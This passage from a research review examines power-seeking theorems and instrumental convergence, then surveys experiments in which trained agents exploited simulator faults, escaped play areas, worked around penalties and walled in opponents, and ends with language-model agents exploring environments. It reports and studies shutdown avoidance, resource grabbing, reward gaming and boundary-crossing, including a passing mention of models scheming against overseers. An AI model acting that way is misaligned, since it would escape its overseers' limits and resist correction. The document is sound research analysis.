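### From open options to resources

Resources don't appear in the theorems. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Part of the difficulty is that their model represents the whole world as a single state with no parts. John Wentworth pointed out in a review published under Turner's post that this makes it hard to say what a resource is or which agents are competing for it.

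Wentworth's example was a real-time strategy game. Given enough time, players can build, destroy or move almost anything, so the distant future depends mainly on a few totals, such as how much of each resource a player has. Agents that want to control anything far away will therefore compete for those few things. On this view, convergence depends on whether a few nearby variables determine most of what happens far away, which is a property of the environment rather than the agents. Turner agreed with the criticism.

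An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares includes resources from the start. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it as a world divided into regions. The agent distributes its resources among them, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the distribution produces.

In a world of this kind, an agent that cares only about region A can have a reason to mine region B. If spending 2 units of fuel in B brings back 10, the agent has 8 more to use in A. It loses nothing by damaging B, because it doesn't care what happens there. If the agent cared about the people living in B, it might leave the fuel alone. The argument also assumes that the agent's goals depend on resources at all, which Turner calls a big assumption.

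Researchers have calculated POWER on small grid mazes. For a very short-sighted agent, it is about equally high at every junction, while for a far-sighted agent it is highest in a few cells central to the whole maze. The same researchers then extended the measure to two agents, one representing a person and the other a more capable AI. On average, the two agents competed over the positions useful for reaching their final goals, even when those goals didn't conflict. This result fits the conjecture about resources, but it comes from optimal play in very small worlds.

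One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose any topping without an argument. Since each could bring about any outcome, they all have absolute power at once. He expects power to be partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

An agent can even benefit from giving up options when it deals with other agents. A car buyer who can prove he cannot pay more than $5,000 may get a better price than one who can pay $10,000.

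### From optimal policies to trained agents

Trained agents rarely follow the best possible policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore replaced the assumption of optimal behaviour with the weaker assumption that changing a setting can redirect the agent's choices. They call such an agent retargetable. The setting could be a reward function or an arbitrary number.

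One of their examples is a program that reads a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. Replacing the 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the program picks B for five of the six numbers. A program that always picks A is not retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for most settings, retargetable agents choose something from the larger set of outcomes. If one outcome is death and the larger set contains everything an agent can do while alive, most settings lead it to stay alive. This holds for a range of decision procedures, including optimal choice, random choice and choice based on learning. The result requires much less than intelligence, and saying that an agent "tends to" stay alive means only that it does so under most settings, not that it has a motive to.

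A trained agent's retargetability depends on exploration. If an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge never leaves the first room, a reward in a later room can't draw it there, and the number of rooms beyond the door has no effect on what it learns. Exploration has to come first, so this argument can't also explain why the agent explores.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that a trained agent acquires some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. If the agent met none of the three end states of the fork in training, for example, those rewards may be consistent with all six orderings of them. Krakovna and Kramár showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result is less worrying if training also shapes how an agent values situations it has never met, as people hope it will.

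In May 2023, Turner added a note to his blog post saying that it was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat the reward function as a description of what the agent wants, but in training it provides a signal that changes the agent. The agent may come to want something else, or nothing so definite. A later footnote to the paper makes the milder point that reward functions sometimes, but not always, describe a trained agent's goals fairly well, as in chess with a reward only for winning. Turner and colleagues also added a warning that optimal policies can differ in kind from the policies agents learn in practice.

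Some researchers reply that certain training algorithms provably converge on the optimal policy if they run for long enough, so what that policy would do is still relevant. The counting argument could also apply to goals that an agent represents internally, however it acquired them. Turner's criticism then leaves open whether trained agents have such goals and plan towards them consistently.

### Objections to the counting argument

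Thorstad has argued against these theorems since his 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that even a sound proof that agents avoid shutdown would not establish that they pursue their goals in catastrophic ways. Keeping its options open helps an agent achieve its goals, but those goals might be to save whales or help people. Avoiding shutdown becomes dangerous if the agent has a harmful aim, and the theorems don't show that it will have one.

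His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If that is right, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland.

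One reply is that no sensible agent would care how many sheep it had counted, so it would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it undermines the original argument. Suppose we divide the end state L in the fork into three states that differ only in the number of sheep. The left road then leads to three of the five end states, and 60% of the possible orderings favour it. If we reject this count because the differences don't matter, we also have to ask which differences among the states outside Dreamland matter.

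This is a serious problem for any argument that counts states without saying what goals are about. Turner argues in the post that if deactivation is a single state, there is no reasonable model in which most agents accept it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it assumes the way of dividing the world into states that Dreamland calls into question.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals are evidence about an agent's actual ones. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffled goals that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that a capable agent with reasonably good training is likewise not just lucky to have acceptable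 values.

Whether this comparison holds depends on how reliably training instils values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do while carrying out a task.

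*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, uses standard decision theory instead of reinforcement learning and reaches a partly negative result. Gallow imagines an agent called Sia who follows that theory but whose desires are unknown, and asks which choices those desires are likely to favour. According to Tarsney, Gallow finds some convergent instrumental goals but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Thorstad adds that agents in Gallow's model tend somewhat to keep their options open, but that disempowering people might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

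Gallow's conclusions depend heavily on how he distributes probability over Sia's possible desires. In an online discussion, he replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and that critics should say which other one they had in mind. That is reasonable, because a claim about what "most" goals favour has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to count or weigh them.

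Other critics reject particular items on the list of useful means. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents will protect their present goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it still has. This challenges Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals, but it doesn't affect the case that they will seek resources and try to survive.

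### How much we can predict without knowing the goal

Tarsney tries to identify what is right in the thesis without assuming a reward at every step or a particular kind of world. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At each point, its choices make certain lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and complete indifference is the only pattern of preferences ruled out.

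In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries always let the agent shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent at the fork values L at 0.6, the better end state on the right at 0.9, and an accident on the right-hand road at 0. It should go right if the chance of an accident is below one in three.

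Survival fits this definition if a living agent can, by doing nothing, get the same outcome as if it had died. Free information fits too, because, as in Good's theorem, the agent can always ignore it. Free information is also where the argument from power comes closest to an argument for exploration. But exploring usually takes time or closes off other possibilities, so the agent's options afterward no longer include all those it would have had otherwise. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous, because it assumes that money, energy or computing power would help with any goal.

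Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of the other two. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. Two kinds of agent make opposite choices, as their expected utilities show:

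| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome but one | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 |

We can't tell which options are more powerful without knowing something about how the agent got its goals. An agent wants protection against the worst outcome if it is easy to please, but a better chance of the best outcome if it is hard to please.

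The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want this, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much to get it. He thinks the thesis may be of little use in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody has a realistic chance of such control and seeking it is dangerous. An agent might also be averse to seeking power as such, and then no goal would be certain to make it seek power.

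Defenders of the wider argument have moved towards adding assumptions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) accept in *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to their critics, that Gallow's result may block some traditional arguments when we are totally ignorant of an AI's goals. They suggest that AI systems may face a hostile environment, where people regularly destroy and replace them, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals. A desire for self-preservation or power would then be more likely to lead to conflict.

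Cappelen and colleagues divide the resulting risk into three parts: the chance that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both happen. With made-up figures of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined risk would be 3%. A risk of that size is enough for their argument, because they regard instrumental convergence as only one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. They also cite recent tests in which language models schemed against their overseers. But the argument depends on how people treat AI systems as well as on the systems' goals, so it no longer follows from arbitrary goals alone.

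## Experiments in which agents reached or crossed the edge of their environment

We can't deduce from theorems about optimal policies in known environments whether a trained agent will climb a wall it encounters. Several groups have run experiments in which agents could climb a wall or find a fault in the environment. Some experiments rewarded novelty and others rewarded only success at a task, and agents crossed limits of their environment in both kinds.

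### A maze with two walls missing

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the direction of the goal. A program tested each network, bred new ones from those with the best scores, and repeated the process up to 250,000 times, but the networks didn't learn while they steered.

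The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the goal. In a maze with dead ends near the goal, this score favours robots that get stuck in them. Novelty search ignores the goal and scores a robot by how far it ends up from where other robots have ended up:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were novel when they were reached. The score is the mean squared distance from x to these k positions. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores about 4.7, and one whose neighbours are 10, 11 and 12 away scores about 122.

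Lehman and Stanley compared this score with closeness to the goal and, in the walled mazes, with picking networks at random. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
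| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the walled hard maze, a robot could reach somewhere new only by getting further through the maze, so the search for novelty led to the goal. Removing two walls opened the maze onto a large empty area. A robot could then earn a high score by wandering off in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning how to get round walls. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is not statistically significant.

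Robots can score well in the empty area because it has so much room, and the edge itself adds nothing to the score. This is the usual explanation and a natural one, but Lehman and Stanley counted solved mazes, not exits, so we don't know how many robots left. The robots also didn't need to prefer new places. A network that always turned left would score well if no earlier robot had ended up on the left.

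The result also depends on which final positions the designer counts as different. In the walled hard maze, Lehman and Stanley divided the floor into 16 squares and treated all final positions in a square as the same. The search needed about three times as many tests but still found solutions. When they instead treated all positions at the same distance from the goal as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Lehman and Stanley didn't try treating the whole area outside the open maze as a single position, but this would probably keep robots inside, because that position would be new only once.

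### Curious agents as game testers

Video game players often get stuck in the scenery or climb out of the map, and studios pay people to find the places where this can happen. At the game company Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues used curious agents to look for such places (*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021). Their test map was 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with lifts, climbable walls and places agents could reach only by a series of jumps.

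The agents received no reward except for novelty. The program stored a new point whenever an agent was more than 5 metres from every point stored so far, and otherwise added a visit to the nearest one. The reward was

r = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits to that point. The first visit earns 0.499, the hundredth 0.4 and the five-hundredth nothing. This falls much more slowly at first than the 1/√N bonus. The 320 agents shared both the counts and a single policy, so each agent's visits reduced the reward for all the others.

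Each run lasted one minute of game time. The next run began at a point on solid ground that some agent had already reached, usually a rarely visited one. This helps a great deal with hard climbs, because once an agent has got halfway up, later agents can start from there.

In about 24 hours, the agents covered 90% of the map's estimated 25,000 reachable points. Gordillo and colleagues compared them with agents that acted at random but restarted in the same way. The random agents reached only the easily accessible areas. They never completed the series of jumps and missed a bridge that was the only way into one area.

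A curious agent also left the map through a segment of the outer wall from which the researchers had removed the collision box, the invisible surface that makes a wall solid. Agents got out in ways the researchers had not expected, too. In an early version of the map, they got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and over the boundary. Elsewhere, agents climbed a sloping corner to a platform they were meant to reach only by the lift. They also found a way into one of two regions that the designers had meant to be unreachable.

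Gordillo and colleagues also added surfaces that froze any agent that touched them, and found all of these traps by looking for places where unusually many runs ended. The same method revealed a gap between two platforms that nobody had known was a trap. These states were irreversible only within a one-minute run, so the testers could let agents fall into them hundreds of times.

The sloping corner fits what the bonus formulas predict, since the platform above it contained unvisited points. The outer wall fits less well. Leaving the permitted area ended the run, so an agent could earn almost nothing outside. If the learning algorithm counted only rewards within a run, as is usual, an agent that left also lost everything it would have earned in the rest of the minute. Those exits look more like a side effect of trying everything near the wall.

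The recorded data don't show whether agents used a hole more often as they learned. To save space, the program kept the route of an exit only if the agent crossed at a clearly different place from earlier exits, which is enough for a designer who wants a list of holes. The comparison with random agents is also limited, because it measured how much of the map the agents reached, not how many faults they found.

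An agent may not need curiosity or learning to find faults in a map. Gordillo and colleagues describe Walk Monster, an older program that the makers of the puzzle game *The Witness* used to find places where players could get stranded or stuck. It explored by fairly simple rules and worked impressively well, but the game was easy to cover because its walkable space was effectively two-dimensional. In a map full of difficult jumps, an agent may need to learn before it can get near the faults.

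### Coverage and the number of faults

A follow-up at Electronic Arts counted faults directly. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, worried that curious agents spread over the whole map when designers often care about one part of it, and that people still had to pick out the suspicious routes afterwards. They recorded experts walking to four hard-to-reach goals, six times each, and trained agents to explore near those routes. The reward was

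R = α · r_curiosity + (1 − α) · r_imitation + r_goal

The curiosity term was the bonus from random network distillation, the imitation term was higher when the agent behaved more like the experts, and the goal term gave 10 points for each step in the goal area. At the start of each run, the program drew α at random between 0 and 1 and gave the agent its value. The agent therefore learned a range of behaviour, from copying the experts to avoiding their routes.

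Once training was over, the program flagged routes that reached the goal but still had high curiosity values, since these differed most from what the experts had done. The comparison was with agents for which α stayed fixed:

| Agents | States covered | Faults found | Faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random α (CCPT) | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and imitation, half each | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
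| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |

The curiosity-only agents covered a quarter more states than the CCPT agents but found fewer faults, at 4.2 per million states compared with 6.8. If agents found faults only by chance as they covered more states, the curiosity-only agents should have found the most. The faults were probably not spread evenly, because the researchers had put many of them in by hand and a shortcut to a goal is most useful near that goal. Even so, where an agent explores seems to matter as well as how much.

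One fault let an agent jump repeatedly in mid-air. Sestini and colleagues report that an agent learned to use it to get over a wall, rather than just triggering it at random. Unlike the exits from the earlier map, this fault led to a large reward, because the goal was on the other side of the wall.

The table has no row for agents given only the goal reward. The researchers expected such agents to find the goal too rarely to learn. According to the formula, the curiosity-only agents also received the goal reward, so we can't tell from these numbers what curiosity alone would have found. The table also gives a single total for each method, with no measure of how much it varied. The method that uses expert routes misses faults far from them.

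More recent studies have gone in two directions. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, continued to measure coverage, using a maze game in which buttons open doors, often in other rooms. One agent acted and earned a reward for observations unlike those in its memory, while a second watched from elsewhere and shared what it saw. Over ten runs on each level, the pair covered more of the game than a single agent, and in less time. The study measured doors and buttons tried, connections between them, and area visited. It didn't measure faults, so it doesn't show whether the extra coverage revealed any.

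The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an agent trained to reach states learns a different policy from one trained to win. It also mentions earlier work at Electronic Arts in which agents with user-chosen rewards found exploits in shooting games. A new study there went back to training agents to win.

### Twenty runs and two ways to score

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Their agent controlled a single forward, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player at roughly human speed. It earned a reward for goals and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. An exploit here is an unwanted way of scoring that works very often because of a weakness in the goalkeeper's behaviour,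 rather than a physical gap in the environment.

The researchers trained the agent 20 times with strong optimisation, each time from a different random starting point. Every run found one of the same two faults. Nine agents learned the same quick shot from the left, and the other eleven learned the same backhand from the right.

The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal too similar to an earlier agent's, meaning one scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. Ten rounds produced the two familiar strategies and eight more. In the first experiment of this kind, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The agents also found ways to score without shooting, which the researchers hadn't expected.

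The list of forbidden shots works much like Lehman and Stanley's archive, but each agent still has to score. Agents rewarded only for the task can therefore find several faults if someone keeps removing the reward for strategies already found. Otherwise, they have no reason to look for a second strategy when the first works 90% of the time. An agent rewarded for covering the map keeps looking, though Fuchs and colleagues point out that this somewhat reduces its performance.

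Even the first 20 agents received a bonus for unpredictable actions, which is part of their learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. The agents in most of these experiments had a similar bonus, usually a small one, so "task reward only" is not strictly accurate.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes the best-known case of agents exploiting their environment without a reward for novelty. Two teams were trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The play area contained walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could drag the boxes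 and ramps and lock them in place, but they weren't rewarded for doing so.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

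Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could move both itself and the box. The hiders responded by locking every box in advance.

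This is good evidence for the usefulness version of the claim as it applies to resources. The hiders didn't need the ramps themselves, but took control of them because the seekers could use them. This behavior depended on having an opponent and on an enormous amount of training.

The agents exploited the simulator in other ways too. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that ran away from the environment, carrying boxes as shields. According to the trade site Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, this happened in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiders then kept running endlessly. The summary also describes hiders that used a flaw in the contact physics to get rid of the ramps, and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. OpenAI remarks that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment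 or its physics engine.

In the standard game, an agent lost 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider could gain at most 2 points per step by leaving, the difference between being seen and being hidden. Leaving was never worthwhile if the penalty applied at every step outside, but if it applied only once, five steps out of sight would have offset it. The agent treats such a rule only as a loss of points, so the rule keeps it inside only while the penalty outweighs the gain from leaving.

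In another version of the game, agents worked around a penalty for approaching the outer wall. The seekers collected food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. At that point, hiders lost 1 point for coming too close to the outer wall only after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders learned to avoid it by staying near the middle, and still pushed the seekers away using a long box. This took twice as much training, while removing the penalty halved the training needed.

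Removing the walls had an effect like the one in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Games between one hider and one seeker went through all six stages with walls, but usually stopped at two without them, with the hiders running away and using boxes as shields. Larger teams without walls still reached four stages. A novelty score and a task reward both produced simpler behaviour when escape was easy, because the agents could get either one without learning anything harder.

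### Curious agents in the same game

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on novelty alone in the same simulator. One method used the count bonus 0.1/√N and another used random network distillation. All the agents and objects started in one quarter of the play area, so that the agents had somewhere new to go.

The curious agents' behavior depended on what the researchers counted as a state. When the state was only the boxes' positions, the agents moved around a lot and kept pushing the boxes to new places. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents observed, the agents moved less and the boxes hardly moved in comparison. Distillation did slightly better than counting when the agents used the full observations.

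The number of possible states may explain this. The program divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so the position of one box on the floor has 30 × 30 = 900 possible values, and the agent has to push the box across the room to see most of them. Adding rotation and two components of speed gives 30⁵, or about 24 million, combinations. Nearly every combination the agent sees is then new, so a slight nudge earns as much reward as a long push.

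Baker and colleagues concluded that competition led to behaviour closer to what people find useful, such as building shelters. Their comparison is less helpful on the question of limits. They measured how far agents and boxes moved and how well the agents learned on practice tasks, but not how often agents left the play area or used a flaw in the physics. The simulator had known flaws and both kinds of agent were available, so they could have tested this directly by counting how often each kind did so.

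### What caused the crossings

The hockey and hide-and-seek agents show that agents can cross the edge of their environment without an intrinsic reward. It is harder to say whether an intrinsic reward makes crossings more likely, because finding a fault and returning to it have different causes.

In all these experiments, an agent probably had to hit a fault by accident the first time, since none had a description of the simulator's flaws. An agent has more chances for such accidents if its behaviour is more varied, and a skilled agent can reach more places where they can happen. This explains why a curious agent that can climb finds holes that a random agent never reaches, why the physics engine threw some agents into the sky, and why two Pong players kept a rally going until they broke the emulator.

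Whether an agent returns to a fault depends on how much reward it can still get there. A novelty reward lasts only until the space behind a hole is familiar. Under the Electronic Arts formula, each stored point yields about 125 in total before its reward runs out, so a hole that led to 100 new points would yield about 12,500 and one that led to a bare ledge very little. A task reward continues as long as the fault helps the agent win, so the seekers had a reason to keep riding boxes until the hiders locked them. Curious agents should therefore move from fault to fault, while agents with a task reward should settle on one. The first 20 hockey agents each settled on one way to score, which fits the prediction for task rewards, though their shots may not have been faults. None of these studies tracked how often curious agents returned to a fault.

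Each existing control covers part of the question. Random selection in the walled maze shows that novelty search does more than vary networks blindly. The random agents at Electronic Arts show that learned skills increase coverage. The penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek area is the closest to a test of the boundary itself, but OpenAI reports only that agents rarely escaped without the penalty, and gives no figures.

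A better experiment would compare agents trained on novelty, agents trained on a task and untrained agents in the same map, with the same faults, after each group had visited the same number of places. Half the faults would lead to new space and half to nothing. If the novelty-trained agents found no more faults than the others, coverage would be enough to explain the faults they found. If they kept returning to faults with nothing behind them, the predictions from the reward formulas would be wrong.

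The published cases are also a poor guide to how common crossings are. Game testers set out to find faults, often plant some to check that the method works, and write about it when it does. The hockey researchers used an outdated version of the game in which known exploits were still open, and OpenAI's list contains only surprising results. Researchers would rarely publish a paper about an agent that explored a level without faults for a day and stayed inside. Gordillo and colleagues do report one small result of this sort, in that their agents got into only one of the two regions that the designers had meant to be unreachable.

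## Exploration and boundary testing by language-model agents

The hockey and hide-and-seek agents had to learn everything from the game they played. The agents now in commercial use start from a language model, which has learned a good deal about how files, websites and people behave by learning to predict text. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a terminal or a browser, and gives it a task in words. Such an agent can find out about a limit without running into it, by reading the rule or working out that one must exist.

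Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning. One widely used form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The reward depends only on the task and is sparse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that intermediate steps receive no reward, so the model has to find a rare chain of correct steps by chance before it can learn much. Models trained this way also tend to settle too early on a few ways of answering, so researchers have brought back the exploration bonus.

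### What a bonus rewards in a language model

The simplest exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, transfers badly to language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) turned each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted these lists into cells and counted the visits to each cell. Most chains landed in the same few cells or next to them, so almost nothing counted as new.

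They then rewarded the model for answers that it had itself considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it and ω shrinks it as training goes on. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω and α are 1 and κ is 3. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11 and a correct answer earns 1.11. At a probability of 0.6, B is 0.51, the cap reduces it to 0.33, and a correct answer earns 1.33. Wrong answers at the same probabilities earn −0.89 and −0.67. The reward is therefore highest for correct answers the model considered unlikely and lowest for wrong answers it was confident in. Because of the cap, a wrong answer can never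 earn more than a correct one.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for uncertainty. Several small networks each predict how well an answer will turn out, and the bonus grows as their predictions diverge. Under simplifying assumptions, this bonus gives the same result as a pseudo-count. Their method scored about 3 points higher than standard training on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

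Other groups reward related quantities. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, so the bonus shrinks automatically as the model becomes more confident. *ExTra* (2026) measures how far apart two chains of reasoning are in meaning, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures diversity using the model's internal activity. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists random network distillation, which rewards prediction error, among the methods still in use.

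Language-model agents have their own version of the noisy-television problem. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards uncertainty about how well a line of reasoning will turn out, and had to exclude from this reward any computer code that the model wrote while solving mathematics problems without tools. The code could not be run, so it was irrelevant to the answer, but it would still have earned a bonus.

### Varied answers or varied conduct

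Nearly all these bonuses reward variety in what the model writes. In a mathematics problem, the environment consists of a question and a checker, so the model has nothing else to explore. A model that gets extra reward for an unusual proof has no direct reason to open an unfamiliar file, and higher scores on mathematics tests can't show whether it would.

A few bonuses do reward an agent's behavior. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching for passages of text. In one version, the agent earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The agent trained with only the task reward improved more, perhaps because the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before this training, which left little room for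 more variety. But the comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus that a model receives when it successfully consults a textbook and then solves the problem. Without the bonus, the model might never try this procedure, which is unfamiliar to it at first. Like the reward for opening boxes in Singh and colleagues' simulation, the bonus encourages a useful habit and has little to do with novelty, but the designers reduce this bonus over time.

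*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* sets a strict standard for curiosity: an agent must act in order to improve its predictions. None of the behavior described above meets it, since drawing more varied answers from a model does not change its predictions about the environment. The paper adds that what a language-model agent learns must persist beyond its context window, and that in open-ended settings the agent should choose its own questions. It concludes that current agents explore by chance.

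### Exploring without being told to

Bandit problems are the simplest test of exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave language models, including GPT-4, machines with two, three or five levers. Unless the prompt told them to explore, the models often committed early to a worse lever. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found much the same with current models, which failed to explore effectively when they had to choose repeatedly between two other agents with unknown success rates.

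This failure to explore probably comes from training. Rentschler and Roberts's small Llama model outscored Thompson sampling on a bandit task after training in which early discoveries helped it later. Ordinary training on separate problems resembles their one-episode blocks, where the agent can't use what it discovers in a later episode.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) found similar results in three text games: a simulated household, a world with scientific rules to discover, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. It reports that current language models explore these worlds poorly, and that agents complete more tasks if they learn to explore before acting.

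*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested whether agents would use complete solutions planted where they would see them. In over 90% of attempts in AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. The paper attributes this to a lack of curiosity. It argues that agents look up what they expect to need and seldom change course when they find something else. More computing time, different tools and different training data made agents more likely to follow up the discovery, but even with the best combination they ignored it most of the time.

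An agent might also avoid using a planted solution because it looks like cheating. The settings that made agents most likely to use the solution also gave the best results on the unmodified tasks, which supports the paper's explanation but doesn't rule out this one. Either way, the agents didn't use information that would have earned them the task reward.

### Thirty hours on an island

All these tests set a task, but in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents none. They put agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there alone. The world reset every hour, but each agent's folder of notes carried over.

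The agents climbed, stacked cubes, drew patterns on the ground and invented sports. They also ran experiments, which showed one agent that throwing the rock hard produced new cubes. Another finding was that an object thrown in mid-air goes higher than one thrown from the ground. Some agents found a technique that the designers didn't know was possible. After the 30 hours, experienced agents generally beat newcomers on four set tasks, such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted the notes on a technique, performance fell on the task that needed it, so the agents had learned something they could use.

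This comes closer to the strict standard for curiosity than the bandit results do, since the agents tested predictions and kept the results. But it doesn't show that expected improvement in their predictions determined what they did next. The exploring was also partly prompted. A file in each agent's folder described it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, and a program told it to continue whenever it stopped. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, but the program that tells agents to continue is part of the basic design.

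The thirteen agents did not converge on exploring the whole island. Eight recorded reaching its highest point, while one never climbed onto a raised platform and spent most of its time drawing with cubes. Some rested, answering each instruction to continue with a single dot. The agent that discovered how to make new cubes said it could now build far more, but from hour 15 it mostly laid out patterns with the original twelve. This is weak evidence that agents don't hoard, because any stockpile would have vanished at the next reset.

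One episode did involve an environment limit. The agent had made up a goal of standing inside the ring, but it couldn't place the ring around itself. It had learned that falling off the island returned it to the starting point, so it put the ring there and deliberately stepped off the edge.

### Instrumental goals on paper

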